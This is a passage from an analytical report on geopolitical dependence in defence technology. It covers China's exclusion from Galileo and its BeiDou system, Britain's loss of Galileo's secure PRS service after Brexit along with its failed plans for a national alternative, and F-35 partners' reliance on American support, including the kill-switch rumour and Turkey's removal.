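The Joint Undertaking was temporary, and from 2007 a new Supervisory Authority would own Galileo and have some oversight of PRS. In June 2006 EU transport ministers began debating China's role, and one European official told SpaceNews that "we cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority". A government that helped oversee PRS might learn enough to disrupt European forces that relied on it. EU governments reserved PRS for Europeans, a policy that later affected Britain.

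*E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) recounts that the United States also objected to Europe giving China access to technology with military uses. Washington had leverage because Galileo needed to work alongside GPS. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered, since European governments had their own reasons to keep China away from PRS.

The EU came to have less financial reason to keep China involved in Galileo. Under the original plan, a private operator would have paid for much of the system and recovered its costs from users. That plan collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the full cost. China's €130 million would have covered only about 4 percent of the €3.2 billion originally projected for deployment. Inside GNSS's *Remembrance of Things Past* cites both security concerns and the failure of the financing plan as reasons why China lost its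 say in major decisions.

The two sides explain China's reduced role in Galileo differently. Gongling Sun, the European representative of China Aerospace Science and Technology, told a conference in Brussels that "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". Hein writes that China's involvement diminished as BeiDou matured. His account is incomplete, because ministers were already moving to keep China off the new authority in 2006, when BeiDou had only three satellites. But in the weeks before the ministers met, China had told European officials that it would expand BeiDou into a global system, which it called Compass in English. When the Europeans raised concerns, Chinese officials replied that Compass was military and Galileo commercial, so one would not affect the other.

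### What China gained from Galileo

China's documented gains were modest. Chinese firms developed receivers and chipsets, three Chinese experts worked at the Joint Undertaking in Brussels, and the two sides had a joint training center in Beijing. The distress transponder and laser reflector gave Chinese engineers experience with Galileo hardware, but neither device generates the timing signals that a navigation system depends on.

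*In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe*, an investigative article, attributes BeiDou's know-how to the partnership, citing interviews with European researchers, diplomatic cables and technical journals. This is plausible, because engineers can learn a great deal in meetings that leave no record of a transfer. But the article places BeiDou within a broader Chinese effort to "buy, copy or steal" technology. Those are different things, and a lawful purchase from a European supplier doesn't show that China took secrets from Galileo.

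The best-documented purchase was of atomic clocks. By June 2006 China had ordered 18 to 20 rubidium clocks from Temex, a Swiss company that also made clocks for Galileo. Temex's chief executive told SpaceNews that China's clocks were about three times less accurate than Galileo's rubidium clocks and resembled a model Temex had designed in the 1990s for a Russian science satellite. Swiss authorities had approved the export. Temex could not sell China the better hydrogen maser clocks without permission from ESA, which owned the technology. Dinerman wrote in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* that China had bought masers, but the manufacturer's account is probably more reliable.

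China's order of 20 Swiss clocks was too small to equip a global system. Each Galileo satellite carries four clocks, so the order would cover only five satellites built the same way. Temex's chief executive said some 80 Chinese scientists had been working on atomic clocks for five or six years and might match his company's rubidium clocks in another three or four. China later put its own rubidium clocks and hydrogen masers on the third generation of BeiDou. The Swiss clocks therefore saved China some time without making it permanently dependent on a foreign supplier.

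China also found a way around European patents. In 2006, Europe and the United States agreed on a common shape for their open signals. Researchers at Tsinghua University published a variant with the same performance in 2010. According to Inside GNSS's *Signal Design, International Diplomacy and the Birth of MBOC*, Chinese technical documents describe the variant as a way to avoid the patent risk.

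### The dispute over frequencies

In 2006 Chinese officials said that BeiDou's encrypted signal might use the same frequencies as PRS and the future American military signal. The problem with sharing frequencies was jamming. The systems would still have worked, because each signal has its own code and a receiver can pick out the one it wants.

A jammer broadcasts noise across a band of frequencies and drowns out every signal in it. If European troops were fighting an enemy that used BeiDou's encrypted signal, and PRS was on a separate band, they could jam BeiDou around the battlefield and continue to use PRS. If the bands overlapped, jamming BeiDou would also jam PRS. China would face the same problem if it wanted to jam PRS. An overlay therefore gives both owners some protection, but it is a greater disadvantage to the side that expects to do the jamming.

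Some of Galileo's backers had once wanted to do the same thing to the United States by placing PRS on top of the American military signal, but Washington threatened to end all cooperation on satellite navigation. Europe gave way, and in June 2004 the two sides signed an agreement that preserved the ability of the United States and NATO to deny navigation signals in a local area (Satellite News, 2004). This weakened Europe's position with China, because moving PRS again would probably have meant reopening the agreement with the United States.

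The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, gives priority to whoever files first. A state then had seven years to begin using the frequencies or lose its claim. Europe launched a test satellite, GIOVE-A, in December 2005 to meet its 2006 deadline. China launched a satellite in 2007 to secure its own claim. But the ITU's priority rule applies to interference, and neither side alleged any, so China had no legal duty to change frequencies.

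By January 2011 the European Commission was calling the overlap "a major problem for the security of the EU", according to SpaceNews. In September 2012 the two sides agreed to hold a coordination meeting in Paris that December under the ITU framework, but an ITU official told SpaceNews that the organization had no mandate to resolve the dispute. Both sides were already launching satellites, which made changes difficult. One industry official suggested that Europe could broadcast PRS at higher power, but expected China to do the same with its own signal.

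It is unclear from public accounts how the dispute ended. An ESA official at the conference where Sun spoke said that "now, no one talks about it any more".

The dates make revenge unlikely as a full explanation for China's choice of the overlay, though some observers thought it was the motive. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) quoted an analyst who wondered whether the overlay was "payback for being booted out of Galileo". But a Chinese official said that China had applied for its frequencies at about the same time as Europe, and the seven-year limit puts Europe's application in about 1999. Officials in Europe also speculated in 2006 that China was threatening an overlay to gain access to PRS, but China did not gain access.

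### From three satellites to a global system

China began work on BeiDou in the 1990s. The first version served only China and nearby areas, using satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above the same point on the equator. A global system also needs satellites in medium Earth orbit, which pass over different parts of the planet.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2000 | First BeiDou satellite launched |
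| June 2006 | Three satellites in use, global expansion announced |
| 2007 | First satellite in medium Earth orbit |
| December 2011 | Initial service from the second generation |
| October 2012 | Sixteenth second-generation satellite due for launch |
| December 2018 | Service extended beyond Asia-Pacific, with 12 more satellites planned by 2020 |
| 2020 | Third generation of 30 satellites completed, global service begins |

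Galileo moved more slowly than BeiDou. In early October 2012, it had only two satellites in orbit, excluding test satellites. BeiDou now has 35 usable third-generation satellites and 15 older ones, while Galileo has 28 usable satellites. BeiDou's public signal is accurate to about 3.6 meters worldwide and 2.6 meters in the Asia-Pacific region.

### Did exclusion create BeiDou?

China had BeiDou satellites in orbit before it joined Galileo, so exclusion cannot be why it started BeiDou. The preamble to the 2003 agreement refers to the "advanced state" of China's satellite navigation work. It is harder to say whether China would have built a global system if Europe had treated it as a full partner.

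China might not have paid for dozens of its own satellites if it had been given access to PRS and a vote on Galileo's future, because it would have had less need for them. Dinerman argued in 2006 that once Europe had ruled out full membership, China had no good reason to accept a minor role. Sun said more generally at the Brussels conference that a country that cannot buy from one supplier turns to another.

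The evidence for an earlier Chinese plan is stronger. China had applied for frequencies and started developing atomic clocks several years before its exclusion, and it ordered the Swiss clocks while it was still a member of the Joint Undertaking. Access to PRS would not have solved China's main problem, because Europe would still have controlled the satellites and the encryption, and China was unlikely to let its missiles depend on a signal that Europe could deny it in a war. Jing Guifei, a Chinese official responsible for navigation, told SpaceNews that every major power now needed a satellite navigation system, and that the United States and Russia had refused China full access to theirs.

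Exclusion may still have sped up work on BeiDou. China launched six second-generation satellites in 2012, if the October launch went ahead as planned, and a SpaceNews editorial had noted a few years earlier that BeiDou was developing faster than expected. But there is no good way to separate the effect of exclusion from that of China's existing plans. Money already spent also gave China little reason to stay in Galileo, since it had committed only €5 million of its first €70 million to Europe in cash, and the rest was for work in China.

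## Britain's loss of Galileo's secure service

British engineers helped to build PRS, Galileo's encrypted signal for governments, but Britain lost the right to use it by leaving the European Union. The EU had denied China access to the same signal a decade earlier. The British government expected better terms because Britain was a military ally and a major contributor. In 2018 it threatened to leave Galileo altogether and build its own satellites. The EU did not change its terms, and Britain never built the satellites.

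### What Britain had put into Galileo

By 2018 Britain had spent about £1.2 billion on Galileo. Industry representatives cited in *A hitchhiker’s guide to Galileo and Brexit* (Besch, 2018) said that Britain had paid about 12 percent of the annual budget since 2003 and won about 15 percent of the contracts by value, a return coefficient of 1.25. This favorable return did not help the government's case when it later asked about a refund.

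Some of this work was hard to replace quickly. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British subsidiary of Airbus, made the satellites' navigation electronics, and the British arm of the Canadian company CGI was developing the encryption for PRS. Britain also provided ground sites. The UK government's *Technical Note*, which set out its negotiating position in May 2018, lists sensor stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island, and mentions a site at Swanwick, in southern England, that backed up Galileo's security monitoring centers in France and Spain.

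### The rules for countries outside the EU

Britain remained a member of ESA, which is not an EU body, but this did not protect its place in Galileo. ESA develops the system and the EU pays for it, so Britain needed a separate arrangement with the EU, as RUSI's *Brexit in Space* explained.

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011) gives every member state unlimited and uninterrupted access to Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) anywhere in the world. Any other country must first sign an agreement on protecting classified information and another on the terms of access. The access agreement may allow the country's firms to make PRS receivers, but not their security modules, which handle encryption. Member states may export PRS equipment, software and know-how only to countries with an access agreement.

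A country cannot get around these rules by building its own receivers, because the receivers need encryption keys. Each participating state has an authority that obtains the keys from Galileo's security center and passes them on to users. Even a country whose engineers had designed the encryption would need a continuing supply of keys. Under the decision, hosting a ground station with PRS equipment also does not make a country a participant, so the South Atlantic stations gave Britain no legal claim to the signal.

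Britain helped make these rules. It was a member state when the European Parliament approved them by 556 votes to 71 in September 2011, according to the Parliament's *Global navigation satellite system (GNSS)* (2011). Britain wrote them into its own law in 2018, two years after voting to leave the EU, according to the UK government's *Transposition note for Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2018). Horten (2018), a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, described Britain as "hoisted on its own petard".

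### The dispute of 2018

On January 24, 2018, the European Commission's secretary-general, Alexander Italianer, wrote to Britain's representative in Brussels. He warned that involving Britain in security discussions about Galileo's development after Brexit "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. Britain was still a member state, but the Commission was already keeping it out of those discussions. The EU was also moving a security facility near Southampton, presumably the one at Swanwick, to Spain, according to Iptegrity's *Ground control to Mrs May*.

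British firms also lost access to contracts before Brexit. As the EU prepared to order more satellites, it added a clause that let it cancel a contract without penalty once the supplier was no longer based in a member state. British companies could still bid, but a buyer had little reason to choose a supplier it might have to replace within a year. Colin Paynter, who ran Airbus's defense and space business in Britain, told a parliamentary committee that to win such work, Airbus would have to move all of it to its factories in France and Germany on the first day of the contract.

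Britain's reply, the Technical Note, warned that shutting British industry out of security work could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost. It also objected that the two sides had agreed in December 2017 to let Britain take part in EU programs until the end of the 2014–2020 budget. Under the same deal, Britain had left Galileo's assets out of the Brexit financial settlement. The government said it had done so on the understanding that it would keep full access. It said the two sides should discuss Britain's past payments if the EU restricted that access.

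Britain agreed not to attend meetings unrelated to security, and accepted that it should have no power to restrict the Galileo service except where British infrastructure was involved. But it insisted on a role in the secure parts of the system. According to the Centre for European Reform's *Moving on after Galileo*, the EU's offer would have let Britain negotiate to use the Public Regulated Service (PRS) but not help design it.

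| | What Britain wanted | What the EU offered |
|---|---|---|
| Use of PRS | Guaranteed and unrestricted | Open to negotiation |
| Security modules | British firms could make them | No role for British firms |
| Contracts | All, including secure work | Some, excluding the design of secure parts |
| Meetings | A seat in security bodies | Observer status in the space agencies, without a vote |

In June the Commission showed member states its differences with Britain in slides that marked British demands in traffic-light colors, with design of the encrypted service in red. Horten reports that Sam Gyimah, Britain's science minister, asked the EU to postpone the order for new satellites, apparently without success. ESA's member states voted on June 13 to go ahead with the order. Guto Bebb, a junior defense minister, accused the Commission of using Galileo as a "negotiating tactic". In evidence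 published by the UK Parliament, he admitted that the vote made it doubtful that Britain could get the decision reversed.

On November 30, 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain would no longer seek access to the secure parts of Galileo, according to the industry association ADS.

### Why neither side would depend on the other

The Commission argued that if British firms made the most sensitive parts of PRS, the EU would depend on an outside country for an essential part of its system. Galileo was meant to end that kind of dependence on the United States. The satellites would be in use for decades, and although Britain might be a reliable ally in 2018, a later British government could refuse an export license during a dispute.

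Britain replied that it had done a great deal for European security and that the Commission's position implied a lack of trust. Besch called it short-sighted to treat Britain as a threat to European autonomy when the two sides had almost identical security interests. That argument is strong on intentions in 2018 but weaker on the Commission's worry about control, because the EU would have had no authority over British suppliers if those interests later diverged.

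Britain's demands came from much the same worry. The government said it could not use PRS for defense, including guiding weapons, unless its experts could check the design and attend the meetings that governed its security. The EU would not let an outsider make the parts that kept the signal secret. Both positions were reasonable, but no compromise could fully satisfy both.

British officials also suspected a commercial motive. The French company Thales was trying to buy CGI's British encryption expertise so that it could bid for PRS work after Brexit. The Centre for European Reform agreed that EU states stood to gain if British work moved to the continent. It also cited the EU's decision that no outsider should enjoy the same benefits as a member, and said many officials in Brussels remembered that Britain had originally opposed Galileo.

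Some member states disliked the Commission's approach. Mairs, in *Britain hits out at Brussels with 'strong objections' over Galileo satellite exclusion*, cited a report in The Times that France, Spain, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Baltic states disagreed with a German-backed effort to limit Britain's role. According to the Centre for European Reform, the objections in Paris and Berlin mostly concerned the Commission's independence in handling the matter, and the governments later approved the satellite order without British firms.

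### What Norway and the United States were offered

The British government also doubted that the EU would ever sign an agreement to let it use PRS, and Norway's experience supported that doubt. Norway belongs to ESA and helps to pay for Galileo. It had signed a cooperation agreement on satellite navigation in 2010, and by 2018 it had a security agreement with the EU covering classified information, but it still had no agreement on PRS. The U.S. Department of Defense was also waiting for a PRS agreement. Besch reported that the Commission planned to finish both negotiations by the end of 2018 and was more hopeful about the one with Norway.

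Norway and the United States were negotiating for access under the 2011 rules. Britain wanted that access and also the right to make security modules, which the rules denied to all non-EU countries. The EU would have had to change its law for a departing member while Norway, which had paid into the program for years, was still waiting for access on the ordinary terms. Norway and the United States could then have asked for the same treatment.

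### The plan for a British system

In August 2018 the government announced an 18-month study of a British satellite navigation system. The Centre for European Reform cited cost estimates of at least £3 billion to £5 billion, or about eight to fourteen times Britain's annual space budget of £370 million. This was less than the €10 billion projected for Galileo, because Britain already had much of the expertise and would not have to meet the requirements of 28 states. Japan and Australia were possible partners.

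Besch reports that some British officials thought a national system would cost no more each year than Britain's payments to Galileo. This looks optimistic, because Britain had spent £1.2 billion since 2003, or about £80 million a year. At that rate, spending £3 billion would have taken more than 37 years. Britain's payments had probably risen by 2018, but they would have had to rise several times over for the officials to be right.

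The military case for a British system was also weak. British forces already worked closely with the United States and could use GPS, and Besch could not see what a British system would add to GPS and Galileo. It would also have complicated joint weapons projects, such as the Franco-British missile program, because the equipment would have needed receivers for all three systems.

The study spent £64.2 million of its £90 million budget, according to The New World's *Government wasted £64 million on post-Brexit GPS scheme before it was abandoned*. It produced outline plans and some work on spacecraft and antenna design, but no satellite. On September 24, 2020, ministers said they would close the study at the end of the month and look at cheaper and less conventional ideas. In the announcement, *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* (2020), the UK government acknowledged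 that the country was "entirely dependent on foreign systems" for satellite navigation.

Two months earlier the government had agreed to invest £400 million in OneWeb, a bankrupt company that was launching broadband satellites into low orbit. The New World reports that ministers hoped OneWeb would make up for the loss of Galileo, although its satellites had not been designed for navigation. A UK Space Agency official later told eoPortal that navigation "wasn't the rationale" for the purchase. But the September announcement named OneWeb among the companies whose technology the new program might use, so some in government evidently saw a connection.

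The new positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) program also failed. According to the UK Space Agency's *Space Based PNT Programme*, it asked industry for ideas, received 20 responses and concluded that it had to refine its requirements before it could plan the next contracts. Moore's *United Kingdom PNT Update* reports that the business secretary closed the program in March 2022, almost four years after Britain first threatened to build its own system, because the government had still not established what users needed.

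### Why the threat had no effect

Britain threatened to leave Galileo and to build a rival system, but carried out only the first threat. It could tolerate leaving because it still had GPS, which was also why few people believed it would spend billions on its own satellites. The £90 million it set aside was only about 2 to 3 percent of the estimated cost. Britain had only a study to support its plan, whereas France had backed its 1985 threat with a demonstrator.

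The EU also had little to fear from a British system. The delay and extra cost that Britain warned about would come from excluding British firms, a risk the EU had already accepted. British satellites would do no further damage, except to make it harder for the two sides' forces to work together. Even the full €1 billion would have been small compared with the €16 billion that the Commission proposed in June 2018 for the next EU space program.

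Britain also threatened to stop its firms from transferring technology to the EU, which might have done more harm. But Airbus could move its work to France and Germany, and Thales hoped to acquire CGI's encryption skills. The companies had good reason to follow the contracts, so the government could not easily use their expertise as leverage.

It is hard to tell whether Britain's warning of delay was right. In 2018 the EU expected PRS to begin operating in 2020, and by mid-2026 it had not reached initial operation. That delay is longer than Britain predicted, but Galileo had repeatedly fallen behind schedule when British firms were fully involved, and no public evidence shows that excluding them caused this delay.

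Britain's bargaining position was better in Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation program. Britain's departure from the EU was the main cause of a €721 million funding gap for six new satellite missions, and ESA's director general warned that work might have to stop. Britain agreed to rejoin in September 2023 (Murphy, 2023, *European Space Agency welcomes UK deal with EU on satellites*). Copernicus makes most of its data public, so the EU could take Britain's money without sharing anything as sensitive as the PRS encryption.

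### What Britain lost and kept

Britain's part in Galileo ended with the Brexit transition period on December 31, 2020. It lost access to PRS, Galileo's secure service, along with its votes on the program and its firms' right to bid for EU navigation contracts. According to Mikalef's *EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement*, it also lost some services of EGNOS, a European system that makes satellite navigation accurate and reliable enough for uses such as landing aircraft. The EU paid no compensation for the £1.2 billion Britain had put into Galileo. Britain was reluctant to press its claim because that would have meant reopening the whole financial settlement.

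Ordinary users noticed little, because phones in Britain still receive Galileo's open signals. Britain also kept its ESA membership, its access to GPS and any skills its engineers had gained, although companies could move the related jobs abroad.

Galileo's open signals have since become harder to fake. Since 2025, receivers have been able to check that a navigation message came from Galileo. In September 2026, engineers in Norway and the Netherlands tested a second check, on the signal that receivers use to measure distance. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* says both services will be free worldwide, so Britain will be able to use them. They protect against spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false signals, but British forces would still need PRS or another protected signal to resist jamming.

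### PRS and Britain's alternatives in late 2026

PRS is now close to initial operation. In June 2026 the board of the EU's space agency approved a reorganization so that staff could support government and military users around the clock, according to Mitchell's *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (2026). The Commission also plans to include PRS in a "Space Shield" that would pool national and EU space systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches secure satellite network, pooling military capacities for shared use*.

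Britain has turned to ground-based systems. Its space strategy of September 2026, excerpted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), allots £248 million to a National Timing Centre and £71 million to a network called eLoran. The Timing Centre will give power grids, banks and telephone networks a source of accurate time other than satellites. eLoran sends long-wave radio signals from transmitters on the ground. These signals are harder to jam than satellite signals because they are far stronger when they arrive, but they cover only a region. Together the two projects cost about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a British satellite system.

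eLoran and the Timing Centre address a real danger, since the strategy estimates that losing satellite navigation for one day would cost Britain £1.4 billion. But they replace only part of what PRS offers. The government wants eLoran transmitters that it can move to war zones, but these would not give British forces an encrypted signal worldwide. The network is also at an early stage. Chris McDonald said on November 26, in his *Science Minister speech at Royal Institute of Navigation* (McDonald 2026), that the Timing Centre should have an initial capability in 2027. On eLoran, he reported only that the government had "engaged industry".

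Relations with the EU have improved. The defense partnership that the two sides concluded in 2025 covers space security, according to the EEAS's *Security and Defence*, and in November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, said they had expanded their cooperation in that area (Report's *Costa* (2026)). But there is no public sign of negotiations on PRS. The main deals expected from the November 20 summit concerned young people's right to work abroad, emissions trading and food checks, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *The U.K. and EU hold a rare summit to strengthen ties* (2026).

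If Britain rejoined the EU, it would regain access to PRS by right. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has not ruled that out but says it is far from imminent. Otherwise Britain would need the two agreements that the 2011 rules require, and would probably be a user with no say in the design, the role it refused in 2018. It would also have to abandon its position in the Technical Note that any gap in British involvement in designing PRS would create "an irreparable security risk", because that gap has now lasted for years.

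## Dependence of F-35 partners on the United States

Countries that fly the F-35, an American-led stealth fighter, own their aircraft but need American data, software and spare parts to keep them useful. Britain was in a similar position with Galileo, whose encrypted signal it could not use without keys from the EU, even though British engineers had helped to build it. The United States removed one partner, Turkey, from the F-35 program in 2019, and since 2025 several other countries have questioned whether to buy the aircraft.

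### What the partners paid and received

Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35. Williams (2012), who signed Canada's development agreement in 2002, explains in *Canada, Democracy and the F-35* that partners that paid more got more influence over the design and better access to the technology. In 2006 the partners began to sign a second memorandum, which covers production, sustainment and later upgrades. It capped what each would pay toward the $21.9 billion in shared costs.

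| Partner | Paid or promised for development | Ceiling under the 2006 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $2 billion | $952 million |
| Italy | $1 billion | $904 million |
| Netherlands | $800 million | $586 million |
| Turkey | $175 million | $690 million |
| Canada | $150 million | $551 million |
| Australia | $125–175 million | $690 million |
| Denmark | $125–175 million | $330 million |
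| Norway | $125–175 million | $330 million |
| United States | The remainder | $16.8 billion |

Each country's cost ceiling was proportional to the number of aircraft it expected to buy. The United States planned to buy 2,443 of 3,173 aircraft, or 77 percent, and accepted 77 percent of the shared costs.

Firms compete for F-35 contracts on value, with no equivalent of ESA's return coefficient, but a country had to join the program before its firms could bid. By early 2006, Canadian companies, universities and government facilities had bid for 340 contracts and won 144. Canada has paid in about $500 million since 1997, and its companies have won more than $1.8 billion in contracts, according to The Aviationist's *Canada Reconsidering F-35* (2025). The second figure is revenue, so Canada's profit was much smaller than the difference between the two.

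### Britain's threat to leave in 2006

The United States did not share the aircraft's source code, the human-readable form of its software. Britain was the largest foreign contributor, and in 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would pull out if the Pentagon would not share sensitive technology. On December 8 a House of Commons committee urged the defense ministry to put most of its effort into a "Plan B". Four days later Britain signed the memorandum. According to a news report that Williams reprints, a senior Pentagon official, Kenneth Krieg, had personally assured the British that the United States would meet their demand for "operational sovereignty".

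Britain had also asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the aircraft's threat data. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch to Hobble Exported F-35s*, says the United States refused in 2009, judging that the partners were already committed. If he is right, this was close to hold-up. Britain had used its threat to win a promise while it could still refuse to sign, but the promise was vague, and Britain had less leverage when the two sides had to settle what the promise meant.

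### The terms for leaving

Like the 2014 testing memorandum, the 2006 memorandum allows a partner to withdraw with 90 days' notice and caps what it can owe on leaving. Geneva Global Defence's *Canada Would Face No Penalties for Withdrawal from JSF Program* (2010) quotes the withdrawal clause, which became a political issue in Canada that year. Industry minister Tony Clement warned that leaving could destroy aerospace jobs and bring lawsuits costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Williams replied that Canada could leave, hold an open competition and still buy the F-35 if the aircraft won.

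The official who told Parliament that withdrawal would not be "automatic or free" also said Canada would have to compensate its partners for research and development, according to openparliament.ca. The clause supports Williams's view of the size of the bill, since Canada could not owe more than $551 million in total. Clement's worry about jobs was better founded, since Williams himself wrote that Canada joined mainly because its firms would otherwise get no work.

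Canada also had a financial reason to stay in the separate 2002 development agreement. Under that agreement, the United States would consider leaving its research and development costs out of the price of Canada's aircraft if Canada did not withdraw.

The United States can also leave the 2006 memorandum. It would then have to use its "best efforts" to keep supporting the remaining partners' aircraft for as long as they needed it, but it would not have to guarantee that support.

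### What the aircraft needs from the United States

Each F-35 carries mission data files, which include a library of radars and other threats. The aircraft uses them to identify what its sensors pick up and to plot the route where enemy defenses are least likely to detect it. According to TWZ, an American unit called the Partner Support Complex programs and tests these files for 11 countries. Those countries pay the unit's full cost, but American policy forbids them to run their own tests outside the continental United States.

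If this work stopped, a country would presumably keep the files it already had, but they would become less useful as an opponent changed its air defense radars. That might take years in peacetime and much less time in a war.

Crews load the files through a computer network, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which the program is replacing with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The network also manages maintenance and spare parts and collects sensor data recorded in flight. Losing it would probably cause trouble sooner than losing new threat data, because ground crews use it for routine work. Several countries have built firewalls to protect their own data in the network, but these would not replace the network if a country lost access to it.

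All F-35 operators share a pool of spare parts. Under a rule the program adopted in 2012, the US government owns every part that is not installed in an aircraft, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. This gives Washington some control over parts in other countries' warehouses. CP24's *Spare parts for Canada's new F-35 fighter jets* (2025) reports that the United States moved some parts from a Danish base to Israel, and that Denmark's government said it had no way to stop such shipments.

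Even with full support, the American fleet is short of parts. GAO found that the share of time the fleet's F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. They could fly all their missions only 25 percent of the time. At those rates, a country with 50 aircraft could expect to have 22 available on an average day, and 12 or 13 fully capable. If deliveries stopped, its mechanics would have to strip parts from the grounded aircraft to keep the rest flying. The Air Force also blamed the decline on corrosion and on new aircraft that arrived with unfinished software.

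Repairs are another weak point. Many electronic components come in sealed boxes that only designated facilities may open, and TWZ reports that user countries do not know how to repair them. The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, also holds important data rights. An engine in good condition could run for some time without the company's help, but older engines will need mid-life servicing over the next several years. Pratt & Whitney is already struggling to meet demand. In 2024, it delivered all 123 of its engines behind schedule.

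The US government also lacks some of the technical data needed to maintain the F-35. GAO reports that, as a result, US maintainers need contractors to repair some corrosion. Buying the data has often been too expensive or slow. When the government promises to support an ally's aircraft, it is therefore also promising work that only its contractors can do.

Losing American upgrades would affect a partner more slowly than losing other forms of support. The partner could keep using the weapons its aircraft already carried, but would not get new weapons, a new radar or better electronic warfare equipment. Few partners could pay for a substitute. In 2019, the main upgrade package, Block 4, was already estimated to cost $12.1 billion to develop, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020). Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) quotes a warning that delayed updates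 could make a whole fleet inoperable. That seems too strong if only upgrades were delayed, but is more plausible if the United States also withheld parts and network access.

No public source reliably estimates how many weeks or months an F-35 fleet could operate without any American support. TWZ expects such a fleet to become unusable "maybe not instantly, but soon enough".

### The kill-switch claim

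In March 2025 the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. News outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then reported that the United States might also be able to disable allied F-35s remotely. The idea seems to have started as an unsubstantiated rumor on social media, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, although similar claims had circulated before.

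Belgium's defense chief, General Frederik Vansina, said on March 5 that "we have no indication that this is possible". Two days later the Swiss defense ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defense. On March 18 the Pentagon office that runs the program said there was "no kill switch", as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

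These denials are not independent evidence, because the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin wanted to protect sales, and Belgium and Switzerland had already chosen the aircraft. But nobody has produced evidence of a kill switch either. Building one would have been risky, since an enemy who discovered it might be able to use it to ground the aircraft. TWZ adds that using the logistics network to ground an ally's jets, if that is possible at all, would breach contracts and might endanger the rest of the fleet.

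Even without a kill switch, the United States could gradually pressure an ally by delaying parts or no longer updating the ally's threat data. Shortages are common, so the ally might struggle to prove that a delay was deliberate. But ending support takes time to have an effect. A country that had stored parts and current data could probably fight a short war without American approval. The Swiss statement may therefore be true for the first days or weeks of a conflict but misleading about a long one.

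Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, agreed that the dependence was real but thought it a smaller problem than many allies' reliance on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions, which would make it hard for them to fight alone in any aircraft. The Swiss ministry conceded that Switzerland could be completely independent only if it developed its own weapons, which the ministry considered unrealistic.

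### Israel's exception

Israel is the only country that has negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the ALIS/ODIN network. It can also install its own software and do major maintenance independently. Israel did not get this exception by contributing more money to development than the eight development partners, since it was never one of them. Britain contributed $2 billion to development but could not get its own reprogramming laboratory.

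There is no clear public account of what Israel gave in return. The arrangement has continuing costs, because Israel has to write and test its own software, maintain its own repair facilities for a single country's fleet, and keep a specially equipped test aircraft. Israel also still needs spare parts from abroad, although it seems to have additional ways of getting them, and it is among the countries that pay the Partner Support Complex to prepare mission data. It could therefore probably keep its aircraft useful for longer than other countries could, but not indefinitely.

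### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined the F-35 program as a development partner in 2002 and planned to buy 100 jets. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defense system, for an estimated $2.5 billion. The Pentagon feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey disputed this and proposed a joint technical group to study the risk, but the United States refused, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. The first S-400 shipment arrived on July 12, 2019. Five days later, the United States announced Turkey's removal from the program, with support from other partners.

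Lockheed Martin formally handed over Turkey's first F-35 in June 2018, but the jet stayed in the United States for pilot training and never reached Turkey. Six Turkish jets are still in storage in the United States. Politis' *Σε διαπραγματεύσεις ΗΠΑ-Τουρκία για παράδοση F35* reports that Turkey paid about $1.4 billion for them. That would be more than $230 million each, so the sum probably also includes other payments to the program. The United States kept physical possession of the aircraft despite Turkey's legal and financial claims to them.

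Turkish firms also lost their place in F-35 production. They had made 1,005 different parts, some of which had no other supplier, according to DefenseMirror's *Turkey's F-35 Program Ouster*. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in July 2019 that moving the work would cost $500 million to $600 million. She estimated that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in future business.

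Turkey has since tried to develop its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, as an alternative to the F-35. The Kaan first flew in 2024, but Turkey still wants the F-35. At a NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, President Donald Trump said he would lift the sanctions that the United States had imposed over the Russian S-400, but he did not promise the aircraft (Straight Arrow News' *Trump to lift Turkey sanctions, but F-35 sale still faces hurdles* (2026)). On December 1, he told reporters that Turkey had agreed to "get rid" of the S-400 and that "we're going to get Turkey the F-35s", according to El Cronista's *F-35 fighter jets* (2026).

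Trump cannot transfer F-35s to Turkey on his own, because a law of December 2019 bars the Pentagon from sending it the aircraft, parts or technical data unless the administration certifies that Turkey no longer has the S-400, according to Enikos' *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that he and the secretary of state would first have to verify the system's removal. Turkey has not named a country that will take the system, and Russia says it would have to approve any transfer. Turkey now seeks at least 40 aircraft, although its defense minister says the old goal of 100 still stands. El Cronista expects Turkey to buy them as an ordinary customer, which would not by itself restore the production work Turkish firms lost.

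### How much the United States depends on its partners

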